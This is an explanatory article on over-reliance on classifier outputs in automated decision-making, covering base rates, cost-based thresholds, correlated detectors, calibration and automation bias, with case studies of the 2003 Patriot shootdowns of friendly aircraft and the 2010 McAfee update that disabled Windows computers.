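# Over-reliance on classifier outputs in autonomous decision-making

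## How an agent acts on a classifier's output, and how errors become wrong actions

Over-reliance on classifier outputs means following a label, score or alarm more than its accuracy and the available alternatives justify. An automated system can do this, and so can a person supervising it. Many automated systems act on such outputs. An air-defence battery fires on a radar track that its software has labelled a missile. An antivirus program removes a file that matches its description of malware. A self-driving car brakes, or fails to, depending on how its perception software labels a shape in the road. A language model working as a security analyst may run a malware scanner and write its report from the results. In all of these systems, the classifier is sometimes wrong, and the harm depends on how the rest of the system treats its output. Statisticians, computer-security researchers and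 psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly separately.

Here, an *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as a missile battery, a car, a robot or a language model with access to tools. A *classifier* is a component that assigns a label, score or alarm to an input. A classifier that looks for one kind of thing, such as pedestrians or intrusions, is usually called a *detector*. Most modern classifiers learn from correctly labeled examples and then predict the labels of new cases.

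### From input to action

An agent usually goes from input to action in three steps. First, the classifier computes a score from an input, such as a record of network traffic. The score rises with the strength of the evidence. Next, comparing the score with a *threshold* gives a label, which is "alarm" if the score is above the threshold and "no alarm" if it is below. Finally, the agent blocks the connection if the label is "alarm" and otherwise lets it through.

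Converting a classifier's score into a label discards information about how confident the classifier was. In scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a two-class classifier returns by default whichever label has an estimated probability above 0.5. The library's developers caution in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* that this default is most likely not the best one for the task. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 also produce the same label, so an agent that receives only the label cannot treat the two cases differently.

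Each input leads to one of four outcomes. An alarm is a true positive if there is something to find and a false positive if there isn't. When there is no alarm, the outcome is a false negative if there was something to find and a true negative if there wasn't. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes this trade-off for software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, where a higher threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. Neither extreme is useful, although a detector that raises an alarm on everything catches every intrusion and one that never raises an alarm produces no false alarms.

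If an agent acts whenever the classifier raises an alarm, and only then, every false positive causes a needless action and every false negative causes a failure to act. Designers can put another sensor, a delay or a human reviewer between the classifier and the action. This helps only if it adds information that the classifier's label did not already contain.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a detector examines 100,000 events a day on a company's network and that 100 of them are attacks. The detector raises an alarm on 95% of attacks and, mistakenly, on 1% of harmless events. Most people would call this a good detector. A day's results look like this:

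| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless event | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are true, which is 8.7%. This share of true alarms among all alarms is the *positive predictive value*. It is low because harmless events outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so that even 1% of them comes to far more than 95% of the attacks. The proportion of attacks among all events, here 0.1%, is the *base rate*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm, gives the same answer:

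P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such a probability by intuition, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

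Axelsson's own intrusion scenario is much harsher than the example above. He imagines a small installation with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. An average intrusion touches about ten records, so he groups the records into 100,000 events. He assumes two intrusions a day, which gives a base rate of two in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms would fall only to about 58%. But a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be true even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system's usefulness much more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

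Axelsson acknowledges that the two intrusions a day are an assumption, and he wanted later work to replace it with measurements. The published detectors he compared are also more than twenty-five years old. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allows, while a few came close to the required rate. However, the arithmetic does not depend on these details and applies to any search for something rare. A better detector would reduce the problem but not remove it.

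In both examples, by contrast, the classifier is very reliable when it raises no alarm. In the table, five of the 98,906 events without an alarm are attacks, or about one in 20,000. The absence of an alarm is strong evidence that there is no attack because attacks are rare, which is also why an alarm is weak evidence of one.

### When acting on a doubtful alarm is right

It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent should ignore a detector whose alarms are 91% false. Whether to act depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* be the probability that the thing is really there, C_FP the cost of a needless action and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. An agent that acts pays C_FP if there is nothing there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. An agent that does nothing pays C_FN if there is something, so its expected cost is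 p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for *p* gives the rule: act when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation in a general form. If correct decisions have their own costs or benefits, each error's cost becomes the difference between the cost of making that error and the cost of deciding correctly in the same situation.

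If blocking a harmless connection does 1 unit of harm and missing an attack does 50, the rule gives the network a blocking threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is 8.7%, so the agent should block the connection, even though more than nine in ten of the connections it blocks will be harmless. Over a day, needless blocks do 999 units of harm and the five missed attacks do 250, for a total of 1,249. Ignoring the detector would let through all 100 attacks and do 5,000 units of harm.

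If a miss causes a loss of only 5 units, the threshold rises to 1/6, about 17%, and an alarm from the same detector no longer justifies blocking. Blocking on every alarm loses 1,024 units a day, while ignoring every alarm loses 500. The two policies lose the same amount when a miss does about ten and a half times as much damage as a needless block.

When there is time to investigate, an agent can do better than ignore the alarm. If a miss loses 5 units, each ignored alarm carries an expected loss of 0.43 units, so a conclusive check is worthwhile if it uses less than that. A check can also be worthwhile when a miss loses 50 units, because acting at once wastes an average of 0.91 units per alarm, but only if the attack does no damage while the check is running. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring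 them all makes the detector pointless, and proposes policies based on waiting. Some agents can't wait, since a missile battery or a car may have only seconds to act.

Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan assumes, for illustration, that the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, and earns 2% on an honest payment it approves. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $20 payment only at about 34%. A system with one fixed threshold would have the wrong threshold for at least one of these payments, however good its fraud detector.

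Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a bad guide here. The network detector's labels are right 99.0% of the time, but a program that labelled every event harmless would be right 99.9% of the time and would never stop an attack. Ling and Sheng point out that if both kinds of error were equally bad, labelling everything as the common class would often be correct. A detector for rare events is worth having because misses usually do more harm than false alarms.

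### What a second detector adds

An obvious way to check an alarm is to run a second detector. Suppose the company installs one with the same rates, 95% and 1%, and runs it on the 1,094 events that set off the first. If the two detectors err independently, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the second will flag 95% of the 95 real attacks, about 90, and 1% of the 999 false alarms, about ten. About 90 of the roughly 100 events flagged by both detectors are therefore attacks, so a second alarm raises the probability of an attack from 8.7% to 90%. If the second detector stays silent, the probability drops to about 0.5%, low enough to justify doing nothing even when a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless block.

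If the new detector makes the same mistakes as the old one, it confirms all 95 attacks and all 999 false alarms, so the probability of an attack stays at 8.7%. This would happen, for example, if the two products were copies of the same software, and it could nearly happen if they were trained on the same data or used the same faulty sensor.

Even a modest amount of sharing between the detectors removes most of the benefit of adding a second one. If the new detector repeats the old one's output on a random 10% of events and judges the rest independently, its own detection and false-alarm rates don't change, but it confirms about 109 false alarms instead of ten. The probability of an attack when both detectors raise an alarm is then about 45%. If the new detector repeats half of the outputs, that probability is under 16%. Detecting this problem requires testing both detectors on the same inputs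 and counting how often they fail together, because separate tests would not reveal it.

Elkan describes a related fault within a single *naive Bayes* classifier, which combines several pieces of evidence as if they were independent within each class. Its probability estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1. An agent makes the same mistake when it counts two copies of one alarm as separate confirmations, and so estimates a probability of 90% when the correct probability is 8.7%.

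### Calibration

The rule for acting requires a probability, but many classifiers produce scores that only look like probabilities. Scores are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive. Calibration is a property of many cases together, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. It is also different from the ability to tell cases apart. If 0.1% of events on the network were positive, a program that gave every event a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the positive ones. Conversely, Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank cases in the right order even though their probabilities are wrong, and recommends finding the best threshold for them by experiment. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries out thresholds on the training data and needs only a correct ranking. Engineers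 can also correct the scores, or convert them into a rule for when a robot should ask a person for help.

Calibration can fail even when the classifier stays the same, because the right probability depends on the base rate. If the network detector is tested on a collection in which half the events are attacks, 99% of its alarms are true. In the field, with the same error rates, only 8.7% are true. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. In this example, odds of 95 to 1 on the test collection become 95 to 999 on the network. The formula assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same as they did in the test, and that only their proportions change. It therefore can't correct the probability when attackers change their methods, or when a car meets a kind of road user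 that was not in its training data.

### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

Psychologists who study people working with automation use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defines in a report for NASA (Skitka, in *Automation*). A *commission error* happens when someone follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or even though other information contradicts it. An *omission error* happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. In detector terms, a commission error starts with a wrong alarm or instruction, and an omission error starts with a false negative.

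Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish *misuse* (over-reliance on automation) from *disuse* (its neglect or underuse). They attribute disuse commonly to false alarms, which they blame on designers who did not consider the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses. Axelsson similarly expected that a security officer who found most alarms to be false would soon ignore all of them, but his evidence came from studies of power stations and other industrial plants because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

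Misuse and disuse can therefore have the same source. Faced with 1,094 alarms a day, one operator blocks every connection without looking and another turns the sound off. Which policy is better depends on the loss from a miss, with blocking everything better at 50 units and ignoring everything better at 5. We need a standard before we can call the first operator over-reliant or the second negligent.

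### When reliance is excessive

Research on human–AI decisions commonly defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Under this definition, each error someone makes by following a source counts as their fault, even if the source is right 99% of the time. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that the word "over-reliance" can hide what is going on. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and one mechanism they describe is *normative reliance*, in which a user learns from experience that unmarked areas usually contain no tumour and so searches them less thoroughly. This is a reasonable response to a good tool when time is limited, but it means the user will miss some tumours that the tool missed.

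In the network example, about one in 20,000 silent events is an attack. If a missed attack is a loss of 50 units, the expected loss from ignoring a silent event is 0.0025 units, so checking every silent event makes sense only if the loss from each check is smaller than that. An analyst who investigates only alarms will make five omission errors a day, but this is still the sensible policy.

This leaves room for real over-reliance, but showing it requires comparing the final decision with, among other things, what the person would have decided without the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several definitions of over-reliance. Suppose the advice and the final decision are both wrong. The traditional definition counts this as over-reliance whether or not the person was right before seeing the advice. If the person was right and then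 switched, the advice caused the error. If the person had already made the same mistake, the advice changed nothing, and a newer framework called Appropriateness of Reliance does not count the case as misplaced reliance on the AI. A researcher who records only final decisions cannot tell these cases apart.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare a person's reliance on an AI with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and weighs it perfectly. They look only at cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and define the *reliance level* as the proportion of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

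In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 70 and the person on 30, and nothing about the questions indicates who is right on each. The ideal policy is to follow the AI every time and get 70 right. A person who follows it in 80 cases, picked more or less at random, can expect to get 62 right, accepting wrong advice 24 times and rejecting right advice 14 times. They would do better by relying on the AI more, even though the traditional count of errors identifies over-reliance as their main problem. Guo and colleagues report that such contradictions occur in published experiments, where teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone but the researchers found that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice.

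Now suppose that in 20 of the 100 cases something about the question, perhaps its topic, indicates that the person is more likely to be right than the AI, and they are right in 15 of those 20. The ideal policy is to follow the person in those 20 cases and the AI in the other 80, which gives 80 right answers in total. Our person already follows the AI in exactly 80 cases, so they neither over-rely nor under-rely on it, but they get 18 fewer answers right than the ideal policy because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss* and separate it from the loss due to relying too much or too little. Telling this person to trust the AI less would make things worse. They need help recognising the cases where the AI tends to fail. The framework also measures both losses by their effect on the final payoff, because a large departure from the ideal level of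 reliance does not matter if the person and the AI are about equally good.

All of this assumes many comparable cases and a known record of who was right, but after an accident there is usually only one case. Harm from acting on a false alarm does not show that the system relied on the alarm too heavily. Investigators have to ask how often such alarms were true under the system's operating conditions, how bad each kind of error would be, and what other evidence the system could have obtained in the time available. If the design left out an easy check, or contrary evidence arrived and had no effect on the action, there is a strong case that the system over-relied on the alarm. If the system had no other evidence and ignoring a true alarm would have been far worse than acting on a false one, acting may have been the right choice even though it caused harm.

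The same comparison works for an agent with no person in it. A researcher can give a language model a task with and without a faulty tool and see whether the tool's output changes a correct answer. Applied to such a system, "automation bias" means accepting an automated output without seeking contrary evidence or despite having it, and implies nothing about the system's psychology. In people, the explanations involve attention, workload and trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, for example, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that practice alone does not overcome it. An antivirus program that removes every file matching a pattern behaves like an operator who approves every removal, but a rule that an engineer wrote fully explains the program's behaviour. For a language model, the explanation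 may lie in its training, its instructions or information it never received, and researchers have to establish which by experiment.

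## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is an air-defence system that combines a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar tracks, and missile launchers. Its task in the war was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could fire in self-defence at an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

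### The loss of the Tornado

The most detailed official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile struck. He and the navigator died instantly.

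The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They challenged the track with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no response. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and they fired. They had about one minute to decide, and they complied with the rules of engagement then in force.

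Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The criteria in its software were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

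Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power supply failure.

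Some power failures of this kind triggered no cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for IFF failure, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. So there was a false negative on the aircraft as well as a false positive on the ground. The board listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although their absence may have made no difference that night, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

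### The F/A-18 and the F-16

Much less is public about the Navy aircraft, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while flying back to his aircraft carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to US Central Command's summary of its investigation, two Patriot batteries mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard procedures for launching missiles. The summary gave no details and did not explain the misidentification. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, likewise reported that the investigators attributed the loss to operators at two batteries.

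The agreement between the two batteries is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were Patriots and a shared design fault could have misled both. Without the full investigation, it is impossible to know whether this happened. The violation of procedures also makes the F/A-18 a less clear case of over-reliance than the Tornado, whose attackers followed their rules.

Between these shootdowns, on 24 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to it, according to a Central Command statement reported by the Associated Press. The missile damaged the radar, and there were no reports of American casualties. It was an anti-radiation missile, the same type of weapon that another Patriot crew thought they were facing a day earlier. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says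 the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site. The F-16's pilot therefore could not tell from the radar lock whether the battery was hostile, just as the Patriot crew could not tell from the Tornado's silence whether the aircraft was.

### A tiny error rate and millions of observations

A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report in January 2005. The task force counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, the groups of radar and launchers that can engage a target. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. Most flights never came near most units, but a unit could observe the same flight repeatedly. The task force put the number of possible observations in the millions and noted that, with so many, even a very improbable failure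 could lead to a shootdown.

Suppose that there were two million observations, and that each had the same small, independent chance of ending in a shootdown:

| Chance of a shootdown per observation | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 2% |

On this assumption, the two aircraft lost mean the system made the right decision about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time. A peacetime trial with a few hundred flights could not distinguish that error rate from zero, or from one ten times higher.

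Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, which the task force describes as a ratio of friendly to enemy objects of 4,000 to 1. Adding the two aircraft makes 11 targets, so about 18% of what the batteries fired at was friendly. This figure understates how unreliable the anti-radiation missile classification that led to the Tornado's loss was, because all nine real missiles were ballistic and the task force's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile. The summary therefore offers no evidence that this classification was ever right, although the war provided a good deal of evidence that Patriot could recognise a ballistic missile.

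### Broad rules, missing information and a hurried crew

Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. Three failures matter most here, and each needs a different remedy.

One problem was the breadth of the classifier's criteria. Broad criteria catch types of missile that nobody expected the enemy to have, but they also misclassify more aircraft as missiles. That matters more with 41,000 flights overhead than over a battlefield with little friendly traffic. If the criteria had been fitted to Iraq's weapons, the missile symbol that the crew misjudged might never have appeared.

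Another factor was the crew's lack of a second source of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that its computer decided when to fire. The board thought that with a better picture of the wider airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without working IFF.

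Delivering the missing equipment would have solved only part of this problem. The task force found that the major air-defence systems in the theatre, including radar aircraft and Aegis warships, lacked the links to share data and could not match each other's tracks. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

IFF could not serve as the second source. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a fault is silent too. The task force says that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, but gives no failure rate. A failure rate of only 1% across the 41,000 flights would have meant 410 silent friendly flights, or about 45 for each of the nine enemy ballistic missiles. The lack of a reply was also already one of the computer's criteria,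 so when the crew took the silence as support for the symbol on their screen, they were counting the same evidence twice.

The crew had little time or reason to disagree with the classifier. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but neglected the specific threats from Iraq and the recognition of false alarms. In simulator studies, psychologists have produced commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice despite having the means to check it. This crew made the one check available, the IFF challenge, and had no contrary evidence in front of them. If anyone over-relied on the classifier, it was mainly the organisation that wrote the firing doctrine and sent the battery into action without its communications.

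The crew could also have checked the classification by waiting, which required no data link. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training discouraged waiting, and if a real missile had been approaching, the delay could have killed them.

### The case for automatic engagement

A Patriot battery that waits until it is certain of a target may be destroyed before it can fire. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and accepts that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. If six missiles arrived within a minute and a crew needed 20 seconds to examine each, the crew could examine only three. Under a rule requiring a careful human check before every launch, the other three would get through.

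Patriot's record against its intended targets also supports automation. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, the task force judged the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders feared chemical warheads, which would have made a single miss disastrous, and this risk justified firing on weaker evidence.

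However, the rule for acting on an alarm compares only firing now with not firing at all. A short delay is a third option, and its value depends on what the crew can learn and what they lose meanwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a missile, *q* the chance that a short delay exposes a friendly aircraft as friendly, and *d* the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of stopping a real missile. With C_FP as the cost of shooting down a friend and C_FN as the cost of letting a missile through, waiting is better than firing at once when

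(1 − p) × q × C_FP > p × d × C_FN

Suppose that both errors are equally bad, and that waiting would reveal 80% of friendly aircraft to be friendly but lower the chance of an interception by 10 percentage points. Waiting is then better unless the crew are at least 89% sure that they are facing a missile. If the missile would arrive before the delay ended, *d* is close to 1 and the threshold falls to about 44%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a crew with a minute to decide should have a different firing doctrine from a crew with five seconds.

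The conditions in Iraq were closer to the first case. Nine missiles in 30 days, or about one every three days, was far from the mass attack that justified the automatic protocol. The task force therefore called Patriot's protocols, displays and software a poor match for the conditions of this war. It criticised the use of automation suited to a mass attack during a slow campaign under crowded skies, which was a narrower finding than SpaceNews's summary that Patriot had too much autonomy.

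The choice may be less clear in future wars. The task force expected Patriot units to face missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, so crews would need to act faster and would have more chances to make mistakes.

### Recommendations and Directive 3000.09

The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work in all failure modes. Both measures address the IFF fault that nobody noticed. The Ministry of Defence stated in May 2004 that the recommendations were "currently being implemented", but did not list any as complete.

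In the United States, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the Mode 4 IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and improving the shared air picture. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over a battery's major actions. Its summary does not record whether these proposals were adopted. There is some reason for caution about the IFF repair, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises before the war, and the task force was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

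More operator control would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew itself made the decision to launch. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has the same problem. Its 2023 text requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level for every case. Because the appropriate level depends partly on the time available to engage, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, the standard gives the least protection when that time is shortest.

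The directive also requires a weapon to have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", according to a Department of Defense release. This requirement is more relevant to what went wrong in 2003. For Patriot, a realistic test would have to include dense friendly traffic, some of it with broken IFF, and a battery cut off from its headquarters.

The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published one by early October. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that shortens testing or limits operators' ability to exercise judgement. One of his six questions, listed by Senator Gallego's office (2026), was how the new directive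 would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on American servicemembers.

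## The McAfee update that disabled Windows computers in 2010

On 21 April 2010, after an update, antivirus software from the security company McAfee wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run, as a virus. The software quarantined the file, moving it to a place where it could not run, and office computers in many countries stopped working. No person checked the detection before the software acted on it, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question the symbol on their screen.

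### From a signature match to a dead computer

Antivirus software compares files and running programs with a list of *signatures*, patterns that identify known malicious programs. McAfee published a new list almost daily, as a numbered DAT file. DAT 5958, released at 6 a.m. Pacific time, included a signature for a real virus called W32/Wecorl.a. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) quotes a McAfee spokesperson describing a threat that attacked critical Windows files and buried itself in memory.

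Windows uses svchost.exe to run background services, and Krebs on Security (2010) noted that malware often injects itself into this process. A signature for such malware has to distinguish infected copies from clean ones, and McAfee's failed to do so on Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Every computer running that version had a genuine svchost.exe and presumably few had the virus, so nearly all the matches were false positives.

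Many companies distributed the new list to their computers through a central McAfee program called ePolicy Orchestrator. The scanner on each computer matched svchost.exe with the signature, tried to clean the file, and blocked or quarantined it. Windows services then began to fail. *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, a Microsoft notice (Newton, 2010), lists the possible results: the computer shut down after a service error, kept running without a network connection, or crashed to a blue screen. Many computers restarted endlessly because they hit the same error each time.

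McAfee released a corrected list the same day, but computers without a network connection could not download it. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) notes that ePolicy Orchestrator appeared to have sped up the spread of the faulty file and could not undo the damage on disconnected computers. McAfee's instructions, reproduced in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), told technicians to carry a repair tool to each computer on portable media. Even this could fail, according to BetaNews' *One very false positive*, because svchost.exe also runs the service that USB drives depend on.

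### How many computers failed

McAfee could not say how many computers the update had disabled. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News (2015), estimated from online postings that the number was at least in the thousands and possibly in the hundreds of thousands. It also reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas.

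InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports a McAfee executive's estimate that the update affected less than half of 1% of the company's enterprise accounts. This is consistent with the larger figures, since one account can cover tens of thousands of computers. In the same article, the head of a computer forensics firm claimed that one multinational lost 50,000. That figure is second-hand, but Reed (2010) gives a more direct one from the University of Michigan's health system, where about 8,000 of 25,000 computers went offline. Staff there shared computers or used paper, and a spokesperson said that patient care did not suffer.

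### Why testing missed the fault

McAfee's spokesperson at first said the update had passed quality testing. A day later the company told corporate customers that its tests had not included Windows XP Service Pack 3 with version 8.7 of its scanner, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010). An analyst cited by ITBusiness.ca estimated that this version of Windows ran on half of all business PCs. A McAfee executive quoted in the same article blamed a recent change to the test environment.

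*Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a system administrator's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer, gives a more detailed explanation. According to this account, another engineer had altered the test environment to match one government customer's computers, and nobody restored the standard set-up. This is one attendee's recollection, though it fits the company's public statements.

### One error on thousands of machines

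The computers all used the same signature, so 8,000 detections in one organisation were no better evidence of a virus than one. Shared errors also do more damage than independent ones with the same average rate. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of losing a vital file to a false detection, and technicians can repair 100 a day. If the errors are independent, about ten computers fail each day and the technicians fix them all by evening. If the computers instead share one signature list, which is faulty on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 computers fail on the same day and repairing them takes 100 days. Over 1,000 days, the company loses about 10,000 days of computer use if the errors are independent and about 505,000 if they are shared.

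### Checks on automatic action and what they cost

Testing each update on clean copies of every common system would have caught this fault. But thorough testing takes time, and customers have no protection from the threat an update targets until testing ends, as eWeek's *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing* points out. Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait, but it would not have helped McAfee, whose tests left out the system that failed.

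A list of protected system files is a second safeguard that works even when testing fails, and McAfee planned one after the incident. Files on the list must be identified by digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, because malware often copies the names of system files. Someone must also update the list whenever Microsoft changes a file. The drawback is that when malicious code is running inside a genuine system process, the software may raise an alarm but must wait for a person before removing anything.

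This wait is reasonable if removing the file would do more harm than the virus. Suppose that losing svchost.exe does 100 units of harm and leaving the virus until a technician arrives does 10. The software should then remove the file only if the probability of infection is at least 100/110, or 91%, by the rule for acting on an alarm. For a DVD player program whose loss does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. ITBusiness.ca describes W32/Wecorl.a as a low-threat virus, which makes automatic removal of a vital file harder to justify.

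Under staged release, a small group of computers receives each update first and the rest receive it some hours later. One of Bruneau's readers already did this and reported that it had worked well. A delay of a few hours would probably have been enough in April 2010, since a customer's complaint thread opened at 9:54 a.m., apparently less than an hour after the release, and McAfee announced the update's withdrawal by early afternoon on the US East Coast.

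Staging delays every good update. Jason recalled one such disaster in about four years, during which McAfee would have released nearly 1,500 daily updates. A four-hour delay on each adds up to almost 6,000 hours without the newest signatures, so the delay is worthwhile only if one disaster does more than 1,500 times as much harm as an average four-hour wait. The harm from waiting depends on how many infections the newest signatures stop in their first hours, a statistic that Jason wanted McAfee to collect. A worm that doubles its victims every hour would have sixteen times as many after four hours. Delay also protects a company only if others install the update first, so the test group needs to include computers like the company's own.

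Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, and McAfee's software did keep a copy of svchost.exe on many computers. But removing the file cut off the network that administrators would have used to restore it. eWeek's *McAfee Scrambles to Contain Virus Definition Gaffe*, about an earlier false positive in 2006, reports that the business version of the product also could not restore files remotely then. A safer design would keep a recovery program that works without the network or the quarantined file. That program would need protection, because an attacker might use it to restore real malware.

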